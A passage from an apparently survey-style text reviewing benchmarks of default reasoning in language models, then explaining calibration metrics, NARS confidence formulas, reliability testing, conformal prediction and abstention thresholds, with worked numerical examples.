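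Sadhu and colleagues ran 900 conversations, with 18,390 questions, on nine models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B, four sizes of Gemma 4 and two of Llama 3.1. They ran Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode, which produces a chain of thought.

Their main measure compares how often a model that has just answered "yes" is correct after receiving a fact that supports the conclusion and after receiving one that defeats it. On chains of defaults, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after 97% of the supporting facts but only 3.5% of the defeating ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 87% and 20%. Across the two kinds of graph, 17 of 19 comparisons showed a statistically significant gap. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence that agrees with existing beliefs and resist evidence that doesn't.

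The name may overstate what the measure shows. After a supporting fact, a model that has just said "yes" only has to repeat its answer. A model that ignored the new sentence and repeated itself every time would show the largest possible gap, so the measure can't distinguish a bias against contrary evidence from inertia. The effect on the user is much the same either way, because the model keeps a conclusion it should have dropped.

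The gap also varies too much to support a general claim that LLMs can't revise their conclusions. For Qwen3-32B on chains of defaults, it was 67 percentage points with thinking off and 1 point with it on. Gemma 4 31B had a gap of only 9 points, and GPT-5-mini had a gap of 67 points on chains but almost none on class hierarchies.

On chains of defaults, the models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 85.1% correctly and gave the right answer after 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that such models understand the new fact but fail to revise the conclusion.

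Part of the split may come from the answer key. As they describe it, the correct change after a defeating fact is from "yes" to "no". The program words each of these facts at random, saying either that the object lacks a certain property or that it is an exception to the rule. Both wordings stand for the same link in the graph, so they have the same answer in the key. But by Pollock's distinction, an exception only undercuts the conclusion, so the careful answer is "unknown".

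Even the plainer wording can have this effect in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Suppose students normally live on campus, people who live on campus normally walk to class, and Ann is a student. If you learn that Ann lives off campus, you lose your reason to think she walks, but she might walk anyway.

GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in only 2% of the conversations in which the correct answer changed, which is further evidence that it wasn't simply sticking with "yes". The result would make sense if the model often switched to "unknown" and was marked wrong under the answer key. However, Qwen3-32B with thinking gave the expected answers almost as reliably after defeating facts as after supporting ones, so at least one model interpreted the sentences in the way the answer key assumes. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of the conversations in which the correct answer changed, which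 looks like a real failure to revise.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact before the conclusion, Gemma 4 31B's success rate at recognizing defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%, and the gap for Qwen3-32B without thinking grew from 67 to 82 points. They suggest that answering the question about the conclusion first helps a model answer both. A user who asks only one of the questions, or words it differently, might see different behaviour.

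Irrelevant facts caused errors mainly in the Llama models. In the easier branching hierarchies, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of the facts about a neighbouring branch, compared with under 1% for GPT-5.1. Llama 3.1 70B often reacted to negative wording alone. When it received another negative-sounding fact after a conclusion had already been overturned, it labelled that fact as weakening 84% of the time, although there was nothing left to weaken.

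Sadhu and colleagues tested eight of the models on 20 newly generated sets of the easier conversations, and each model's accuracy barely changed from one set to the next. So chance in the choice of conversations doesn't explain the results, but any doubtful convention in the answer key would affect every new set too.

### Writing an exception that does no other damage

In *DeFAb*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) require a model to state the exception itself, which is harder than choosing between "yes", "no" and "unknown". Suppose a set of rules implies that bears hibernate, and therefore that polar bears do, but someone has observed a polar bear that is active in winter. The model has to supply an exception that allows for the observation. "Polar bears don't hibernate" earns full marks. "Bears don't hibernate" also allows for it, but earns half because it overturns the correct conclusion about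 grizzlies. What the model learns about polar bears should leave its other conclusions unchanged. Cooper and Velasquez call this requirement conservativity, and it is another form of the irrelevant-fact row of the test.

In an easier task, the rules lack a default and the model picks the missing one from about six candidates. The main set has 374 of these and only 35 tasks that ask for an exception, on biology, law and materials. The table gives the percentage correct for the four models that Cooper and Velasquez tested:

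| Model | Exception, answered directly | Exception, reasoning step by step | Missing default, worst of four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 37.1 | 92.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 7.9 | 87.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.8 | 27.6 | 7.8 |

In their summary, Cooper and Velasquez give the best model's score as 65% and contrast it with a logic solver that gets everything right. But 65% is DeepSeek's average across two prompts, on which it scored 37.1% and 92.9%. Someone using that model would pick the better prompt and get closer to 93% on this kind of task, though the margin of error is wide with only 35 tasks. The same change of prompt reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct answers by more than half.

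The low figures in the last column come mostly from one of the four wordings, ordinary English prose. All four models scored between 15% and 22% when the rules were written that way, and between 73% and 94% when they were in formal or semi-formal notation. Cooper and Velasquez attribute the drop to a sharp increase in answers their software could not read. The software has to turn each answer back into a formal rule before checking it, and this step failed about two and a half times as often on the prose version as on the purely formal one. A human reader may have been able to understand some of the answers that the software could not.

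They argue from the results that current models don't reliably reason with defaults, partly because the models have no explicit record of which beliefs are open to revision. The failures look too mixed to support that conclusion. On the exception tasks, Kimi's main problem was the format of its answers, while Claude had trouble with the task itself. The software couldn't read 81% of Kimi's answers, but 72.5% of the rest were correct. It could read Claude's answers much more often, but only 16.6% of those were correct.

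*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) also asks models to write exceptions, then tests them on new facts. Each of the 600 problems contains a default and several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects. The problems use bare letters, but in everyday words one of the defaults could read "anyone who lives with a smoker coughs, unless they are abnormal". The model sees who lives with whom, who smokes and who coughs in each world, and has to write a single rule that says who is abnormal. The rule must remove every conflict between the default and the facts in all the worlds. Calling everyone abnormal would do that, so a solver also counts the exceptions and compares the total with the smallest number that could work. The solver then applies the rule to five worlds the model hasn't seen.

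Batzoglou tested eleven models in versions available between January and March 2026. These are five of them:

| Model | Valid on the worlds shown | Extra exceptions per world | Average length of rule | Valid on fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 12.3 | 69.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8% |
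| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19.0% |

(Length counts the symbols in the rule. Extra exceptions are those beyond the solver's minimum, averaged over valid rules.)

GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but its rules were several times longer than most and rarely stayed valid given new facts. Batzoglou attributes this to case-splitting, in which a long rule can describe the particular people who didn't cough in the worlds shown without capturing why. For example, it might pick out people who live with two smokers and a non-smoker, or with a smoker who lives with nobody else. Across all models, rules no longer than the one used to build the problem stayed valid on fresh worlds 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer rules.

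Missing information made the rules more likely to fail on new worlds. In one version of the task, some facts are unknown and the rule has to work however they turn out. Claude Opus 4.6's rules did this for 99% of the problems on the worlds it was shown and 49% on new ones, compared with 100% and 87% when it had all the facts. Even the rules that still worked on new worlds usually marked more objects as abnormal than necessary. In the versions that didn't require a rule to work for every possibility, this excess was about one object per world larger on new worlds than on those shown.

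When a system writes its own exceptions, the add-and-remove test therefore also needs facts that the tester has held back from it.

### Textbook patterns and witnesses

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) is the broadest of these studies, but it tested the oldest models. It gave 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, questions built on 20 patterns from the literature on defaults, including Tweety, the Nixon diamond and Lifschitz's blocks. A typical question asks whether, if dogs have tails and David is a dog, we can reasonably infer that David has a tail. Each pattern has 20 ordinary versions and 20 with invented words, and the model answers "yes" or "no". On the patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

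These high scores depend on how the question is worded. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the conclusion follows deductively. For David the dog it doesn't, because "dogs have tails" allows exceptions. On this pattern, the 28 models averaged 80.5% when asked whether we can reasonably infer the conclusion, and 25.1% when asked whether it follows deductively. Models that did better on one version tended to do worse on the other. Many seem to have read "dogs have tails" as "all dogs have tails", or to have favoured "yes" regardless of the question.

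A model that makes this mistake gets the first row of the add-and-remove test right for the wrong reason, and it should then run into a contradiction when the exception arrives. The models handled the simplest case well. When told that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, 87% of the time they avoided concluding that Tweety flies. That case only requires a model not to contradict a sentence it has just read, whereas in DERELAB the fact that defeats a conclusion may be several steps away from it.

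Here, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among the models that had scored above 75%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the mistaken answers of three models and found several kinds of error: treating a single exception as a refutation of the default, requiring deductive proof, focusing on exact percentages, and reasoning well but then stating the opposite conclusion. They suggest that the models may overthink these questions, or that the reasoning exposes gaps in their understanding. Yet thinking nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap in DERELAB, and in DeFAb it helped two models and hurt one. Its effect therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

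Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown's DEFREASING (2025) covers less variety in far more depth, with about 95,000 questions on how properties pass from a class to its members. They tested 12 models on five rules. Cooper and Velasquez later gave 100 of the questions to each of their four models. GPT-5.2-chat scored 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 59%, DeepSeek-R1 1% and Kimi-K2.5 0%. Almost every response from the last two was empty or unreadable. Both had scored above 90% when choosing missing defaults in formal notation, so their low scores here reflect a mismatch between the models and the test software.

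Cor Steging, Silja Renooij and Bart Verheij (2025) test how models handle defeat among arguments, using puzzles about witnesses who contradict one another. Suppose Alice says that the suspect was at home, Bob says that Alice is lying, and Carol, whom nobody disputes, says that Bob is lying. Carol's statement defeats Bob's, so Alice's stands again. A program can lengthen or branch such a chain and still compute the answer. The models they tested often failed on short puzzles, and even models built for reasoning made mistakes on more complex ones. This pattern matches the last row of the add-and-remove test, because Carol's statement removes the defeater, which is Bob's statement.

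Newer models have appeared since each of these studies, in some cases several generations of them. The scores describe the versions tested, with the prompts and software of the time, and don't show the limit of what current models can do. The problems in the tests' design will stay relevant longer than the scores.

### Where the right answers come from

Scoring any of these tests requires knowing the right answer. Testers usually get it by writing down every relevant rule and fact, choosing a logic, and having a program compute what follows. DERELAB, DeFAb and ABD all work this way, which makes them easy to extend and prevents disputes over individual answers.

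Cooper and Velasquez report that a logic program answered all 409 tasks in their main set correctly, in under 50 microseconds each. A perfect score is expected, because the program receives the rules in formal notation and carries out the same procedure that generated the tasks and their answers. The result confirms that the answer key is consistent and that the tasks take little computation. A solver for a logic that settles conflicts between defaults differently could score below 100% without making any error by its own rules.

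So the score doesn't mean that the solver would give a better answer to a question about a real bear. It can't read the field notes or check whether "bears hibernate" was a sensible default. Someone would have to translate the notes into rules, and could make mistakes in doing so. Once a problem has been translated into correct rules, though, there is little reason to use an LLM instead of the solver.

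The alternative is to ask people how new information changes a conclusion. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) describes a set of questions that Rachel Rudinger and colleagues introduced in 2020, in which people judge whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if people are performing on a stage, you would naturally conclude that they are performing for an audience, but you would be less sure after learning that they are at a rehearsal. The question contains no rule about rehearsals. This is much closer to what a user needs, but the answers are only as reliable as the judges' agreement. The questions also test only the direction of the change, so a model can correctly answer that the rehearsal weakens the conclusion and still conclude that there is an audience. GPT-5-mini may have made the same mistake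 with its defeated conclusions.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken took their answers from experts, and they note that ordinary people often resist some of the inferences that experts accept. For example, if Fido is unusual because he has three legs, the experts still apply the default that dogs are hairy, but many people become wary of applying other defaults to an animal they know is odd. Who is right depends on what else tends to be unusual about three-legged dogs, which the question doesn't specify. DERELAB has no human comparison, so nobody knows how many people would give the answers in its key.

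### From closed rules to open situations

In a closed test, the reasoner doesn't have to work out which facts are relevant. Every fact in DERELAB either connects to the conclusion through a stated rule or doesn't connect at all, so the model only has to follow the rules. Suppose you learn instead that block A is made of ice and that someone left the heating on overnight. No rule mentions ice, so a solver that has only the rule about heavy blocks will still conclude that block A is on the table, which is correct by the test's standard. An LLM may well infer that the block has melted. That answer would be better, but a test built on invented words can't reward it, because the words were invented to exclude such knowledge.

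There is good reason to keep a model's prior knowledge out of these tests. When Cooper and Velasquez replaced real names with invented ones in comparable exception tasks, accuracy fell by 19 points on average. Some of the success on real names may therefore come from memory, though unfamiliar words may also be harder to work with. The difference may not matter to a user asking about polar bears, who can still use a remembered answer, but it matters to someone asking about a new drug or a customer the model has never heard of. For them, the score on invented names is probably the better guide, provided somebody has stated all the rules.

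Test failures carry over to open situations better than successes do. If an engine keeps a conclusion after reading "block A is an exception to this rule", there is no reason to expect it to detect an exception made in a remark on page 40 of a report. Passing shows only that the engine can revise when the defeater is explicit, nearby and phrased as a rule. With a long report, it must also recognize that the remark is a defeater.

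Users can test an engine under more realistic conditions by using past cases from their own work. A hospital could choose patients whose diagnosis changed, give the engine the notes from before the decisive blood test, and then add the test result. In a separate run, it could add a result that had no bearing on the diagnosis. The doctors' later conclusion serves as the correct answer, and the defeater appears in the same form as it would in the hospital's normal work. However, the doctors may have been wrong. An LLM may also have seen published versions of the cases, so recent, unpublished ones are better.

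The sample is also skewed, because the hospital can only pick cases in which somebody noticed that the diagnosis had to change. The files also include patients whose exception everyone missed. Their recorded diagnosis is wrong, so an engine that caught the exception would lose a point.

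## Measuring whether stated confidence is accurate

An engine is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its statements prove true. A hospital can check this by running the engine on past cases, recording the probability it gave each diagnosis, and counting how often the diagnoses it put at 90% were right. Calibration suits defeasible conclusions because it doesn't require proof of any of them. But somebody has to find out eventually which ones were true, so it works for diagnoses and ferry times but not for questions that nobody ever settles.

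### Counting outcomes

The tester groups conclusions by stated probability and compares each group with the outcomes. Here is a constructed record of 400 conclusions:

| Stated probability | Conclusions | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 164 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 71 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 56 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

If 0.9 were accurate, we would expect 180 of the first 200 to be true, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. The actual count is 16 lower, a gap of nearly four standard errors, and chance alone would produce such a shortfall less than once in a thousand tries. The group at 0.5 is 6 above its expected count, with a standard error of 5, so chance could easily explain that gap.

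This calculation treats the 200 conclusions as independent. Suppose they came from 20 reports, ten from each, and each report's conclusions were either all correct or all wrong. The tester would then have only 20 independent cases, and the same gap of 0.08 would be 1.2 standard errors.

Most studies of LLMs summarize such a table by the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the conclusions. Here it is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.06, or about 0.058. The ECE depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between groups. Even a perfectly calibrated engine will almost always have an ECE above zero on a finite record. In a group of 100 conclusions with a stated confidence of 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.04.

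The Brier score needs no groups. For each conclusion, take the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the conclusion is true and 0 if it is false, and average (p − y)² over all the conclusions. Lower is better. In the group at 0.9, each true conclusion adds 0.01 and each false one adds 0.81, so the score is

(164 × 0.01 + 36 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.154

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the engine had stated 0.82 for every conclusion, it would have scored 0.148, the best score possible with a single number. Miscalibration therefore accounts for only 0.006 of its actual score of 0.154. The rest arises because its stated confidence did not distinguish the false conclusions from the true ones.

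### Calibrated but useless

Recall the engine that was right about all 950 ordinary birds and wrong about all 50 penguins. If it had stated a probability of 0.95 every time, its ECE would be zero and it would be perfectly calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, make the general point that stating one's overall accuracy every time always gives an ECE of zero. (The first author is Shuoyuan Wang, not Pei Wang.)

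Testers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The bird engine scores 0.5, which is what randomly assigned probabilities would score on average.

A user who cares about penguins should check calibration on the penguin questions alone. That leaves 50 cases instead of 1,000, which is enough to detect an engine that is always wrong but too few to detect one that is slightly overconfident.

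### Turning f and c into a probability

None of this works directly on NAL's two numbers, because confidence isn't a probability and frequency alone ignores the amount of evidence. In his 1995 thesis, Wang combines the two into an expectation,

e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

which is also the formula that ONA uses when it sets priorities. For a belief at (0.9, 0.729), such as the inherited one that penguins fly, it gives 0.729 × 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.79.

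The expectation is the midpoint of the interval in which the frequency must lie after k more observations. It equals (w+ + k/2) / (w + k), the frequency the system would have if half of those k observations were positive. With k = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of another success.

Wang introduced the expectation e to choose between competing answers. In one of his examples, one answer has two observations, both positive, and another has six, five of them positive. With k = 1, their expectations are 0.83 and 0.79, so the system picks the first. With k = 10, they are 0.58 and 0.63, so it picks the second. Wang accepts either choice, but the same two observations can't justify both 0.83 and 0.58 as forecasts. The choice depends only on which expectation is higher, so the system can use expectations to choose answers even if they don't match observed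 frequencies.

Wang also describes e as the system's estimate of a future frequency and as a bet the system would accept, so it is fair to test e as a forecast. There are several reasons to expect e to forecast poorly.

The formula pulls every number towards 0.5. Suppose a system believes that birds fly, at (0.9, 0.9), and learns that each of 1,000 animals is a bird, at (1, 0.9). It gives the claim that each animal flies an expectation of 0.79. If 90% of them fly, as its belief about birds implies, its forecasts are 11 percentage points too low.

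The pull toward 0.5 hurts calibration more when there are many alternatives. Suppose a patient has exactly one of 100 diseases, and the system has no evidence about any of them. It gives each statement "the patient has this disease" an expectation of 0.5, but only one of the 100 statements is true. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that a predictor has to obey the rules of probability to be calibrated on certain sets of related statements, so incoherence matters here even if nobody is placing bets. For the 100 diseases, the expectations would have to add up to 1, but they add up to 50.

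Some statements have no matching outcome to count. In the thesis, "cats are dogs" can have a frequency above zero because cats and dogs share properties. No survey of cats could confirm or refute that number. A tester should therefore use only statements about observable events.

Goertzel reports that some work on NARS uses "expectation" for f × c, which he renamed power, so the meaning of the word also needs checking. For the belief about penguins, f × c is 0.66 instead of 0.79.

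A user could replace the formula with a conversion fitted to the frequencies, confidences and outcomes of past conclusions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods for correcting a model's confidence after training. The simplest, histogram binning, replaces each group's stated probability with its observed rate, so the 0.9 in the table would become 0.82. A conversion fitted to NARS would need refitting whenever someone changed k. It would also treat penguins and robins alike, because they inherit the same frequency and confidence.

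A brief search of arXiv, the preprint archive, found no study that compares NARS's numbers with outcomes. The closest match was Goertzel's comparison of NARS with PLN. A calibration study may exist elsewhere. Without one, users have no published evidence that conclusions with an expectation of 0.79 come true 79% of the time.

### How well LLMs judge their own answers

LLMs are easier to test because a user can ask them for a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 this way. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct.

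That nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and when judging whether a given answer was false, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues varied only the difficulty by giving each model a person's sex and minimum age, then prompting it to guess the age at death and the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true chances from US life tables. The models' stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

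People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A user can't correct for it by subtracting nine points from every stated confidence, because that would lower the ones that are already too low.

On this task, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence averaged 53.4% and it scored 53.8%, while Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8% and it scored 53.0%. Chat models also gave a multiple of 5% about nine times in ten, so small differences between their stated confidence levels mean little.

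Newer models did well in ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, who put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. These are some of the Brier scores:

| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
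| Random guess among four options, stated at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The human score comes from one person with internet access and a minute per question, so it is a rough comparison. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. That guesser is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence is 25% and it is right 25% of the time. Its score is poor only because it has no knowledge to draw on. A model with more knowledge that still scores worse has lost the whole benefit of that knowledge to overconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, isn't the best calibrated. Its Brier score equals Claude's to three decimal places, so this comparison only weakly supports the claim.

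Calibration also depended on the type of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenes and about the exact wording of well-known books. On questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, the better models' stated confidence was 25%, but they were right more often than that. Presumably some options were more plausible than others, which improved the models' guesses without raising their stated confidence.

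### What training does to the numbers

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure the model was, so a confident wrong guess scores no worse than an unsure one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract a Brier penalty from this reward, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer stated at 0.9 then earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 0.1 earns −0.01. They prove that a model maximizes this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

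They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues later applied the same method to Qwen3-8B, training it on mathematics. The table gives the ECE in each case:

| Model | Training | Same kind of task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None of this kind | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 |
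| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | None of this kind | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for correctness | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | The same, after a preparatory stage | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks for both models. Adding the Brier penalty improved calibration in every case, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a developer who tested the first model only on the kind of task it was trained on would report a calibration error of 0.03, while a user with different questions would get an error of 0.21.

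The second study also shows why the penalty isn't enough on its own. Before training with it, three models in the study gave a probability below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, including the wrong ones. A model learns only from the probabilities it outputs, so one that almost never outputs 0.3 gets almost no reward for doing so when 0.3 is appropriate. After training with the penalty, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on one set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The preparatory stage gives the model practice across the whole range of probabilities before the penalty is applied.

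Another way to get a probability is to ask the model the same question many times. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

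In more than 650 experiments, nearly all models trained only to predict text were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation, parts of which they have proved. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, shifting some probability away from the answers it rated most likely would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such an easy change. Later training for helpfulness or correct answers has a different aim and often left models overconfident.

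Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration in mathematics, sometimes by making models underconfident. When a text-prediction model reasoned through school maths problems, its most common answer could be almost always right yet appear in far fewer than all 50 samples, which put its measured confidence well below 100%. Most users work with models that have had further training, and few will pay for 50 answers to one question.

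### How many cases it takes

A few hundred cases are enough to show that a stated 0.9 is really 0.82. Much higher reliability needs far more. Suppose the engine fails with probability p on each case, independently. The chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. At 30 patients a day, a hospital would need nearly three years to collect them. If one case fails, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total.

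Even a perfect record is only modest evidence that a system will keps avoiding failures. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, then after n cases without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about a half when n is large. For example, a system that has handled 30,000 cases without a failure has a roughly even chance of handling another 30,000 without one.

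The test cases must also resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each kind of case must be as probable in the test as in operation. Suppose one real question in 1,000 is about a penguin, and the tester leaves penguins out. An engine that always answers penguin questions wrong could pass all 30,000 tests and still fail ten times as often as the bound allows.

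Testing of this kind is impractical for the most critical software. Aircraft designers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours of flawless operation to support, or over 300,000 years for one aircraft. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote about validating such "ultra-high dependability" in 1993. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, their 2014 paper, discusses a theory in which assessors first judge how likely it is that the software has no faults that could cause a serious failure. If they put that at 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fail in that way, however long it runs. Failure-free operation then adds support. Littlewood and Strigini propose experiments to validate the theory, so they don't treat it as settled.

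Proving that a non-axiomatic reasoner's program is correct doesn't establish any limit on how often its conclusions will be wrong. A bug-free NARS will still conclude that Tweety the penguin flies if nobody has told it about penguins.

### When the cases or the system change

All these figures describe one engine on one stream of cases. When a new disease reaches the hospital, the old record covers patients unlike those now arriving.

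NARS also revises its beliefs with each input, so after a month of use the hospital has a system that nobody has tested. The system may well be better because it has more evidence, but it may also be overconfident if it has counted the same report twice.

The hospital could use a frozen copy that has been tested, but it would lose the learning that was its reason for choosing NARS. Or it could keep testing, using only the latest 200 conclusions. That would reveal a fall from 0.9 to 0.82, but 200 cases without a failure only support an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. A longer record would give a tighter bound, but it would include cases from earlier versions of the system, so the bound might not hold for the current one.

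Outcomes may also be missing for the diagnoses that nobody doubted, if doctors order follow-up tests mainly for the doubtful ones.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee without requiring calibrated probabilities. The engine reports a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. For diagnoses it could work like this:

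1. Take 99 past patients whose true diagnosis is known, none of whom the engine has learned from.
2. Score each patient as 1 minus the probability the engine gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth surprised the engine.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, report every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning every one the engine puts at 0.15 or more.

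If the new patient is like the others, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. The argument holds wherever the numbers come from, so NARS's expectation could replace the probability. A badly chosen number would only make the sets larger and less useful.

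The new patient is "like the others" if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the 100 patients would not change the probability of the data. A new disease breaks this assumption. An engine that learns after scoring the 99 old patients and before scoring the new one can also break it, because it no longer scores them all in the same way.

The 90% is also an average over all patients. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients have a rare condition, and the set never includes it. The guarantee still holds if the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of the others, because that makes about 90% overall. The hospital could require 90% within the rare group, but it would have to know who belongs to that group and collect enough past cases of it. If the hospital wanted the set to omit the right diagnosis no more than once in 10,000 cases, it would need at least 9,999 past cases. With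 fewer, only a set containing every possible diagnosis would meet the guarantee.

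## Choosing when the system should not answer

Conformal prediction reports more possible answers when it is less certain. An engine can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Whether it should abstain depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how serious a mistake would be.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong one costs 99, and silence is worth 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average value of giving it is

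p × 1 − (1 − p) × 99 = 100p − 99

This is positive only if p is above 0.99. At 0.98 the engine should stay silent, although it would be right 49 times out of 50. In general, if a right answer gains G, a wrong one costs L and silence is worth S, the engine should answer only when p is above

p* = (S + L) / (G + L)

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applies it to the tests developers use to compare LLMs. Many of these tests give 0 for either a wrong answer or no answer, so p* is 0 and guessing never lowers a model's score. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average. Ravikumar cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining questions they shouldn't answer. That average comes from 20 datasets but only two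 pairs of models.

### Fewer errors, fewer answers

The engine had assigned each of the 400 conclusions in the constructed record a value of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5. The record shows the gains and losses from raising the threshold. Each right answer again counts as a gain of 1.

| Answer if the stated probability is at least | Right | Wrong | Total if an error costs 2 | Total if an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
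| 0.5 | 291 | 109 | 73 | −254 |
| 0.7 | 235 | 65 | 105 | −90 |
| 0.9 | 164 | 36 | 92 | −16 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents 73 errors but also 127 right answers. If the penalty for an error is 2, p* is 0.67, and the rule correctly gives the second row.

If the penalty for an error is 5, the threshold p* is 0.83, so the engine gives the 200 answers it rated at 0.9. The expected gain is 80, but only 82% of the answers are right, so the engine loses 16 and would have done better not to give them. The gap at 0.5, where 56% of the conclusions were true, does no harm because both numbers are below the threshold.

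Small errors in stated confidence matter more when wrong answers are penalized heavily. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 99. At a stated confidence of 99.5%, the expected gain is 0.5 points per answer. If the engine is right only 98% of the time, it loses an average of 1 point per answer. A tester would need about 300 such answers with no errors to support the claim that fewer than 1% are wrong.

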